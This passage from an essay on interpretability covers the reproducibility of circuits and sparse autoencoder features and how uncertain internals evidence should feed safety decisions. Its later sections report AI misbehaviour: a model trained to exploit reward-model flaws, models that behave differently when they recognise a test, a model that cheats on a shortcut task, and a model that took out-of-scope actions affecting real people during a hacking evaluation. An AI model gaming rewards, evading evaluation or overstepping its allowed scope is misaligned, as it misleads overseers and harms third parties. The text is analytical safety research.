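A circuit assembled from the edges that searches return most often has no such guarantee. No search may have returned that combination, so researchers have to test it like any other candidate. The majority sets in Pythia passed this test, probably because the searches had most of the important edges in common. Averaging parts also worked for Golowasch and colleagues' neurons with two or more spikes per burst. An assembled circuit is more likely to fail when the working circuits share few edges, as in some of the searches on indirect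 object identification.

### When to group circuits before counting

Hadad and colleagues' toy network shows both the value and the limits of grouping. Its correct output is $x_2$, and five circuits produce it with no unnecessary parts: $v_1$ alone, and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or its duplicate $v_3$ with $v_4$ or its duplicate $v_5$. If all five circuits have equal weight, $v_1$ has an inclusion probability of 0.2 and each of the other four parts has 0.4. The table shows the results of applying a threshold of one half in different ways.

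| Method | Parts kept | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Count each part separately | None | Always 0 |
| Merge duplicates, then keep one part from each group that passes | $v_2$ and $v_4$ | $x_2$ (correct) |
| Merge duplicates, but first give the two mechanisms equal weight | $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_4$ | Always 0 |

Merging duplicates raises the inclusion probability of each pair to 0.8, which restores the circuit. But when the two mechanisms have equal weight, every group has a probability of exactly 0.5, and the rule combines two working circuits into one that fails because their outputs cancel. It is therefore safest to sort circuits by mechanism before merging interchangeable parts and counting them within each mechanism.

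Transfer tests can help with the sorting but are not enough. If a circuit for one kind of prompt fails on another, as in the two-rule task, the two kinds need separate counts. If they were pooled equally, an edge that only one rule uses would have an inclusion frequency of about one half, and small fluctuations would decide whether it passed the majority threshold. If the circuits transfer, they could still contain different mechanisms that each work for all the prompts. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether Pythia has several independent pathways for copying. The heads that all the conditions share make a single mechanism more likely.

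Grouping circuits also requires evidence from interventions, because circuits with the same normal output can respond differently when disturbed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a network of rhythmic neurons, which can reveal differences in their connections that are not visible in the undisturbed rhythm. The equivalent test for two language-model circuits would be to make the same change inside each and compare the effects.

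Grouping interchangeable edges, even when well justified, is unsuitable for some purposes. An analyst who wants to know how a model copies words can treat the edges as one, but someone who wants to stop the copying needs a list of every edge in the group.

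## Sparse autoencoder features across random seeds

The model's architecture determines which edges exist between attention heads, so the edges are the same in every search. Many researchers now build explanations from learned features instead, and a second training run may not produce the same features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's activations in units that researchers hope are easier to understand. If $a$ is the list of activations at one layer for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

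$$\hat a = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, the coefficient $c_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active on this token, and $b$ is a constant vector. The $m$ directions form the *dictionary*, which has far more entries than $a$ has numbers. An encoder computes the coefficients from $a$, and a decoder adds up the directions, weighted by their coefficients. Training makes $\hat a$ as close to $a$ as possible while keeping nearly all the coefficients at zero. One popular type, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients for each token. An older type, which uses ReLU, penalizes the total size of the coefficients.

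Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and describe it, for example as "adverbs that express frequency". The features in attribution graphs come from transcoders, which are closely related to these autoencoders.

### Same data, different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed for their starting weights differed.

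Feature 500 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 500 in the other, so the features have to be matched before they can be compared. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The cosine is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. They ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions, which determine what a feature adds, and once on the encoder directions, which determine what it responds to. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

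By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features. Chance does not explain this overlap, since the best match among 32,768 random directions in this space would have a cosine of only about 0.15. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the share was 30 per cent.

The share of features without a partner fell slowly with more seeds. With nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in a dictionary still had no partner in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levels off above zero, so some features might never have a partner, however many seeds are added.

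Many of these "orphans" are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had an alignment of 0.10 and an unrelated description. A clear description therefore does not show that another run would find the same feature.

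The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. The number of shared features can still rise when the overlap falls as a percentage. Thirty per cent of a 131,000-feature dictionary is about 39,000 features, compared with about 14,000 in the smaller dictionary, although these figures come from different models.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, computed something much closer to an inclusion probability. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and, for each feature in one of them, recorded the share of the other 95 that contained a match, meaning a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the original. They also compared types of autoencoder, all with 16,384 features.

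| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features found in at least 95% of other runs | Features found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible type also reconstructs the activations worst. These shares look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but they come from a different model, a dictionary half the size and a rule that ignored the encoder, so the two sets are hard to compare.

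### Why inclusion probabilities need common units

An inclusion probability requires a variable that means the same thing in every candidate. Economists could check whether a regression included primary schooling because they all used the same column of data. Each autoencoder learns its own features, as if each economist had made new variables by combining the columns. The analyst first has to decide which features count as the same across autoencoders, and the inclusion frequencies depend on that decision.

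Suppose that some of a model's activations lie in a plane, and that every dictionary covers the plane with four features 90 degrees apart. Each dictionary can reconstruct any point in the plane exactly as a sum of at most two neighbouring features, whichever way the four are oriented, so nothing determines their orientation. If five dictionaries are rotated by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 45 degrees relative to a sixth, their closest features to any given feature of the sixth have cosines of 0.98, 0.94, 0.87, 0.77 and 0.71 with it.

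| Cut-off | Dictionaries that contain a match | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | All five | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 10°, 20°, 30° | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 10°, 20° | 0.40 |
| 0.96 | 10° | 0.20 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.90 changes the feature's label from robust to fragile, although the dictionaries are the same. The frequency of 1.00 at the lower cut-off is the more misleading figure, because it would be 1.00 even for features whose directions are arbitrary. Every feature in one of these dictionaries is within 45 degrees of some feature in any other, which is a cosine similarity of at least 0.71, so it always finds a match at 0.70.

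The example also shows that two features can match a third without matching each other. The north-east feature in the last dictionary matches both north and east in the first, which are at right angles to each other. The frequency can therefore depend on which dictionary the analyst starts from. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) keeps the 0.7 cut-off but ignores the sign of the cosine, so its rule would also count north and south as the same feature.

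Real dictionaries are just as sensitive. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, with 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings chose the same partner for 67 per cent of features, but only 2 per cent also passed the 0.7 cut-off. With 50 million tokens, the figures were 83 and 29 per cent. Reconstruction was already close to that of the large run, so dictionaries can perform alike without sharing many features.

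The agreement on partners may be partly an artefact of both runs starting from the same random weights. In two of the three matched example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights.

### Matching by what features do

Features can be compared by their activations as well as their directions. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can point in exactly the same direction but never be active together, or be active in perfect proportion but point at right angles to each other. This can happen even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly.

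One-to-one matching also fails when one dictionary splits a feature that another keeps whole. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model, if the feature splits into $n$ parts that are active on separate inputs and share its activity equally, the cosine between the whole feature's activity and each part's is $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.71 for two parts and 0.58 for three, so a three-way split fails a cut-off of 0.7 even though the parts together retain all of the feature's activity. The proposed remedy distributes each feature's activity over all its counterparts, so it would assign a third to each of the three parts.

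Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matches by intervention in vision models. Li removed a feature from the model, separately removed its match from another seed's dictionary, and compared the two changes in the output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a dictionary with directions kept random.

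Cosine similarity predicted most of these results, but the fitted cut-off for decoder directions was 0.96. If language models behave similarly, many features that pass a cut-off of 0.7 are not interchangeable in practice.

### Combining dictionaries

One response is to combine several dictionaries. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tried two methods. *Naive bagging* averages the reconstructions of autoencoders trained from different seeds. *Boosting* trains each new autoencoder on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct, then sums the reconstructions.

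Gadgil and colleagues show that averaging the autoencoders' outputs is equivalent to concatenating their dictionaries and scaling down the coefficients, so eight autoencoders give a dictionary eight times as long. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest counterpart in any of four other runs. On Gemma 2-2B, stability was 0.63 for bagging, 0.58 for boosting and 0.27 for one large autoencoder with the same number of features.

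Bagging also scored better than a single small autoencoder, but some of that gain comes from having more chances to find a match. A feature in a bag of eight can be matched to a counterpart in any of 32 other dictionaries instead of four, so its score can rise without the feature becoming more reliable.

Near-copies are a practical problem too. Gadgil and colleagues removed 20 gender-related features to make a profession classifier less biased. Boosting did better than both bagging and the large autoencoder, while bagging did worse than the large autoencoder on all four pairs of professions, probably because copies of the removed features remained.

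Gerasimov and colleagues used the frequencies to build a single autoencoder, the counterpart of a consensus circuit. They pooled the features of many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the result. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder. Some features drifted towards less reproducible directions during the extra training, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction.

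### Should training aim for consistency?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should aim for features that are consistent across training runs and routinely report how consistent they are. If the features change with every run, researchers have to describe them again each time, and any circuit built from them is hard to check. The paper measures consistency as the average cosine similarity between paired decoder directions from different runs. This reached 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common.

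Song et al. found TopK autoencoders among the most consistent types, whereas Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov et al., found them less consistent than ReLU autoencoders. Song et al. chose the settings that made each type most consistent, and their ReLU autoencoders had many rarely active features, which lowered the average consistency. So the ranking of architectures seems to depend on tuning and on how consistency is measured.

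Two runs may also agree only because they used the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, had started from one seed, and they suspect this helped an earlier study match features across layers.

A dictionary can be accurate even if it is inconsistent across runs. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 160 entries on an artificial data set with 80 true features. The average cosine similarity with the true features was 0.95, but the average between runs was only 0.77, because the spare entries could end up with different directions in each run.

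Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from one run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked them correctly about 87 per cent of the time. The best single predictor was a feature's closeness to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Matched features were active on the same tokens and second-best matches were not, which suggests that theTML recurrences were not just accidental matches with a neighbour.

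### Many useful dictionaries or one true one

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features a model truly uses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Features in a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so they are not basic units. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing whichever size suits the task. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend presenting features as one valid approximate decomposition.

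Some concepts may have more than one correct set of features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) considers concepts that vary continuously along a curved surface. A dictionary can represent such a surface with a few directions that together span it, or with many features that each respond to a small patch.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view. They assume that activations are sums of a few items from one fixed list, and prove that under this assumption larger dictionaries should recover more of the list, starting with the most common items. In two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in each of five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared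 with at most 15 per cent for principal components, an older way of finding directions.

The two sides disagree more about rare features than common ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that almost never recurred across seeds were active less than half as often as stable ones, and that removing four times as many of them did less damage than removing stable ones. But a feature can recur because it is common in the data or because the training method favours it, so recurrence supports Peng and colleagues' theory but doesn't establish that the list exists.

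### Missed features and arbitrary ones

An orphan feature might be *missed*, meaning that the model has a definite direction that other runs failed to find. Or it might be *arbitrary*, like north in the compass example, meaning that other runs covered the same region in other ways. We can't tell which is true from the feature's low frequency alone.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested autoencoders on a constructed case with 100 known features, 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time. The features they learned in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs and matched the true ones poorly, even though the plane itself was partly reproducible. The learned directions there were therefore arbitrary, although the plane contained real features. In GPT-2, the unstable features also concentrate in a region that recurs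 across seeds. This suggests that many of them are arbitrary in the same sense, but it does not show which ones.

The simplest of several possible tests for an individual orphan feature is to add it to a dictionary that lacks it, retrain briefly and measure reconstruction on new text. Reconstruction should improve noticeably if the dictionary had missed the feature, but only slightly if the feature is an arbitrary choice within a region the dictionary already covers.

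Changing the settings can also show why a feature is missing. Peng and colleagues tracked a feature for words beginning with "a", which faded in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in larger ones. It did not fade when they let more features be active at once, so the medium-sized dictionaries had missed it because their limit on active features was too strict.

Ablation can also help, but only if the analyst also removes the best combination of features from the other dictionary and compares the effects. Removing any direction in an important plane will change the model's output, so an arbitrary feature can easily pass a simple ablation test. If the two ablations change the output in the same way on new inputs, the other dictionary contains the same information, divided differently among its features. Li's experiments include replacements of this kind, with up to eight features each.

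When the individual directions are arbitrary, the region they span may be a better unit for averaging. In the compass example, every dictionary contains the plane, so its inclusion frequency is 1.00 at any reasonable cut-off. However, a region is much harder to describe in words than a single feature, and researchers trained autoencoders to get readable descriptions.

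## Evidence from model internals in safety decisions

Officials sometimes have to decide before researchers agree on one explanation. In the American debate over capital punishment, studies using much the same data concluded that executions prevent murders, cause them or make no difference. Durlauf, Fu and Navarro (2011) tried to explain why the studies disagreed in *Capital Punishment and Deterrence*.

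### Twenty estimates of deterrence

The study used murder rates for 3,054 counties from 1977 to 1996 and varied four modelling choices. The first was whether the murder rate responds to the risk of punishment linearly or along a logistic curve, which keeps each person's probability of committing murder between 0 and 1. The second was whether an execution has the same effect in every state. The third was how potential murderers weigh the chances of arrest, a death sentence and execution, and the fourth was how to handle counties with no murders in a given year. The workable combinations gave 20 regressions.

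The table groups the estimates for a state with average characteristics by the first two choices, which account for most of the spread from −63.6 to 20.9.

| Assumptions | Regressions | Net lives saved per execution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, same effect in every state | 6 | 15.0 to 20.9 |
| Linear, separate effect for each state | 6 | −63.6 to −23.5 |
| Logistic, same effect in every state | 4 | −5.3 to −1.7 |
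| Logistic, separate effect for each state | 4 | −16.5 to −11.6 |

An official who saw only the full range would learn that the research was inconclusive. The table also shows which two assumptions to debate, because the estimated effect is that executions save lives only in the first row, which relies on both. Durlauf and colleagues thought economic theory gave little support to either one. The standard errors ranged from about 12 to 50, so none of these estimates was clearly different from zero.

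Durlauf and colleagues gave every regression the same prior weight and calculated posterior weights within two groups, because the sample sizes differed. In each group, a single logistic regression received all the weight. Both of these regressions implied about 15 extra murders per execution, with a standard error of about 12. A weighted average would therefore have hidden the fact that other assumptions reverse the sign. It is also unclear which assumption the data favoured, because the draft's text describes these two regressions as having the same effect in every state, while its results table lists them as having separate effects.

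Averaging had been useful for a narrower question. *Model Uncertainty and the Deterrent Effect of Capital Punishment*, a 2009 study by Cohen-Cole, Durlauf and colleagues, averaged over the assumptions of two conflicting papers and found only weak evidence of deterrence. In the later study, Durlauf and colleagues put less emphasis on averages because people who disagree about the assumptions could reasonably choose very different priors. They also argued that policymakers need to know what outcomes to expect under each policy and have no use for the true model in itself.

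In the National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), an expert committee reviewed the whole literature and concluded that it was "not informative" about whether capital punishment raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. Steel calls the spread in Durlauf and colleagues' estimates a critical part of that report, but the committee's own summary puts more weight on flaws the studies shared. None accounted for the severity of the alternative punishments, although states that execute more people may also impose longer prison sentences. Many also assumed that potential murderers respond to the actual risk of execution, which even a well-informed researcher would struggle to calculate.

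Averaging can't correct flaws that all the results share, whether those results are regressions or circuits found with the same corrupted prompts. The committee added that a lack of evidence favours neither side, and that people still have to judge whether the death penalty deters murder, though they can't claim that research supports their judgement.

### An audit with a known answer

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety evaluations help developers decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards it needs. Most of the evidence is about the model's behaviour, but some developers also examine its internals for objectives that its behaviour might not reveal.

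Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

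The claim was that the model had a general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, rather than just a list of odd habits. To test this, the researchers checked whether it would exploit flaws it had read about but never practised exploiting. It did, which a list of trained habits would not explain.

The audit is weaker evidence for the value of looking inside models. The successful teams combined sparse autoencoders with unusual prompts and searches of the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed. The features an autoencoder learns also vary between training runs, so an autoencoder from another run might have given the teams different clues. Three of the four teams succeeded, but with so few teams and unequal access, we can't estimate how often such an audit would work. The researchers could check the teams' answers because they had planted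 the objective. Nobody can do that for an ordinary model, so an auditor would need to report which other objectives could explain the same evidence.

### Do models behave well because they recognise a test?

A more pressing question for developers is whether a model that behaves well in a test will also behave well outside it. The model might behave well because it has recognised the test, and it may not mention this in its written reasoning. Anthropic examines this possibility in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

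In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured the model's unexpressed awareness of being tested and then suppressed that awareness. The method uses a *contrastive vector*, the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of texts, such as scenarios that look like tests and scenarios that don't. Subtracting the vector while the model runs should weaken its representation of being in a test. If the model behaves well only because it recognises tests, it should then behave worse.

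*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card, reports that under suppression the model cooperated more with human misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even then, it showed misaligned behaviour less often than two older models did without suppression. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain part of the model's good behaviour, mainly its resistance to misuse.

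But the vector may have represented more than awareness of tests. If it also represented caution, subtracting it would make a model more likely to help with misuse even if the model had never been aware of a test. Subtracting random vectors of the same size would show whether steering itself is harmful, but not which concept was suppressed by subtracting the original vector.

The summary also reports that awareness of the test was detected inside the model in about 29 per cent of audit scenarios, and suggests that behaviour in the other 71 per cent is a more reliable guide. This is true only if the detector rarely misses. If it caught half of all cases and never raised a false alarm, the model would be aware of the test in 58 per cent of scenarios, including about 41 per cent of those where the detector found nothing.

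A similar doubt applies to a finding in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve users' goals, and that analyses of its internals indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. Awareness is one explanation for an active representation of transgression, but the representation might also be active because the prompt mentions a prohibition, without affecting what the model does.

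*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic scores audit transcripts for evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that readings from inside the model connect the awareness to a specific choice. Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model, scored at least 6 in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

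cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without the direction and size of the effect, readers can't correct the other test results for it. The 43 per cent also depends on the cut-off of 6, just as an edge's inclusion frequency depends on the pruning threshold. Publishing how many transcripts received each score would be easy. It would be harder to confirm the judge's causal claims, since that requires changing the awareness and observing whether the choice changes too.

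Researchers can do a rough version of that experiment from outside the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a test that offers a tempting shortcut and added one sentence telling the model that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 (Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards) cheated fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on a single test, and peralice calls it tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would matter for any estimate of how often the model cheats in ordinary use.

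That sentence gave the model two pieces of information: that it was in a test, and roughly what the test measured. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, separated the two in experiments at OpenAI on long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective of the evaluation shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective shifted the rate in the other.

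All six models studied did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when tested. The models with the largest gaps were those that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose. So a model can be aware of a test and still behave worse in it. An analyst who considers only "aware" and "unaware" omits the possibility that the model knows it is being tested but misunderstands why, and changing the probabilities assigned to those two explanations would not reveal the missing one.

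### Uncertainty in words

Anthropic expresses its overall judgement of such evidence in words. A central claim of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Each argument alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

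Four moderate arguments combine into a strong one only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose each one divides the odds of hidden misalignment by four. Four independent arguments would reduce even odds to 1 to 256. If all four depended on the same test results, the odds might be only slightly lower than 1 to 4. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which could weaken more than one of the arguments. Verbal probabilities make this kind of shared weakness hard to see. A short statement of which arguments share evidence would help more than replacing each phrase with a number.

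### Choosing which edges to disable

Decision theory offers a way to choose when explanations are uncertain. Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, considers a government deciding whether to expand a job-training programme. People who take the training find work more often, either because the training helps them or because people with better prospects are more likely to take it.

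Suppose the first explanation has a probability of 0.60. Common practice is to select it and act as if it were certain. Averaging counts only 60 per cent of the estimated benefit, so the programme is worth expanding only if that estimate is at least 1.67 times the cost. If the estimated benefit is ten times the cost, both approaches lead to the same decision. Kaptein shows that averaging is useful when neither explanation is close to certain, the explanations imply very different effects, and the loss from a decision is sensitive to the size of the effect.

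Kaptein's analysis assumes that exactly one explanation is true, but people with good prospects might be more likely to take the training and also benefit from it. Circuits can also coexist, which changes what researchers should do.

In the three-edge example, the candidate circuits were {a, c} with a weight of 0.40, {b, c} with 0.35, {a, b, c} with 0.15, and {c} and {a, b} with 0.05 each. Suppose researchers want to stop the behaviour by disabling edges. In the middle column of the table, the model uses only one of these circuits and needs every edge in it. In the last column, the model has all five, and any intact circuit is enough to produce the behaviour.

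| Edges disabled | Chance of success with one unknown circuit | Result if all five coexist |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | Fails, because {b, c} remains |
| b | 0.55 | Fails, because {a, c} remains |
| c | 0.95 | Fails, because {a, b} remains |
| a and b | 0.95 | Fails, because {c} remains |
| a and c | 1.00 | Works |
| b and c | 1.00 | Works |

Disabling *c* alone will probably remove an unwanted behaviour if the model relies on one unknown circuit, but it will not if the circuits coexist, even though the weights are the same in both cases. The risks are reversed for a behaviour that researchers want to keep, such as refusing dangerous requests. Disabling *a* would have a 0.60 chance of destroying that behaviour if the model relies on one circuit, but would do no harm if all five coexist.

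Disabling more edges usually damages other abilities. Suppose that each disabled edge costs 10 units and that failing to stop the behaviour costs 100. If $q$ is the probability that the circuits coexist, the expected costs are

$$\text{c alone: } 10 + 100\,\big[1 - 0.95(1-q)\big] = 15 + 95q, \qquad \text{a and c: } 20$$

Disabling both edges is better when $q$ exceeds about 0.05, so a researcher who is 90 per cent sure that the model uses only one circuit should still disable both. Researchers have to estimate $q$ from experiments that damage the model, not from the candidates' weights.

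### If the intervention works, who needs the explanation?

A practical engineer might find all this unnecessary. The engineer could disable c, test the model on prompts not used in the search, and disable a as well if the behaviour persists. If the behaviour stops, it makes little difference whether c belonged to the single correct circuit.

The calculation supports this approach if the tests are reliable. Suppose that $q$ is 0.20. Disabling c then fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 0.24. If the tests always detect the failure, the engineer pays another 10 units in those cases, for an expected cost of 12.4. That is much cheaper than disabling both edges from the start. But if the tests detect a failure only with probability $d$, the expected cost is

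$$10 + 0.24\,\big[10d + 100(1-d)\big]$$

If we ignore the cost of the tests, this exceeds 20 when $d$ is below about 0.65. So the engineer does not need the explanation as long as the tests would reveal most failures that matter.

That is hard to guarantee under unfamiliar conditions. The circuit {a, b} might operate only on a kind of prompt that the tests don't include. peralice's results may be a warning of this. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the benchmark's environments, which are designed to tempt it, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that was not designed as a trap.

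Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The case shows how much a change of conditions can reveal, although it did not test an internal intervention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

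An explanation can suggest where to test next. If {a, b} and {c} are both plausible, researchers can look for prompts on which the two circuits would give different answers. An engineer who knows only that disabling c worked can't choose tests this way. Keeping the rival explanations is therefore most useful while there is still time to run another test. Even so, an explanation does not automatically do better in new conditions, especially if researchers checked it on the same familiar prompts.

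### The costs of reporting distributions

The ACDC searches on Pythia took roughly 10 GPU-hours per circuit, so 100 resamples for one behaviour would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, even in models that small. Kaptein's conditions suggest running fewer resamples when all the plausible circuits lead to the same intervention, because further runs may be scientifically interesting but won't improve the decision.

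Full distributions are also hard to read. A complete report on one behaviour in GPT-2 small would contain an inclusion frequency for each of 32,491 edges and a measure of jointness for each of about 528 million pairs of edges. No one deciding whether to release a model could use it. Durlauf and colleagues' results are readable because they give the quantity policymakers care about, lives saved, under each set of assumptions. Circuit researchers could publish a table like the one above, showing each proposed intervention's chance of success under each assumption, and keep the edge frequencies in a data file for other researchers.

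The third drawback is political. A developer could cite a wide spread of explanations as a reason not to delay a release, and a critic could cite the same spread as a reason to stop it. The National Research Council's committee warned against one version of this mistake, pointing out that failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. The right response to uncertainty also depends on how much harm each possible error would do. In the three-edge calculation, a small chance of coexistence justified the stronger intervention because failure was much worse than disabling an extra edge. If disabling that edge did more harm relative to failure, the same chance could justify doing less.

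Developers can less easily use uncertainty as an excuse if they state in advance which results would change their decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic's judgements about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold are "a function of vibes", even though most of the resulting decisions are good. For biological risks, Mowshowitz wants to know what higher score would have triggered the next threshold. A similarly specific rule for the three-edge example could be to disable both a and c unless experiments put the probability of coexistence below 5 per cent.
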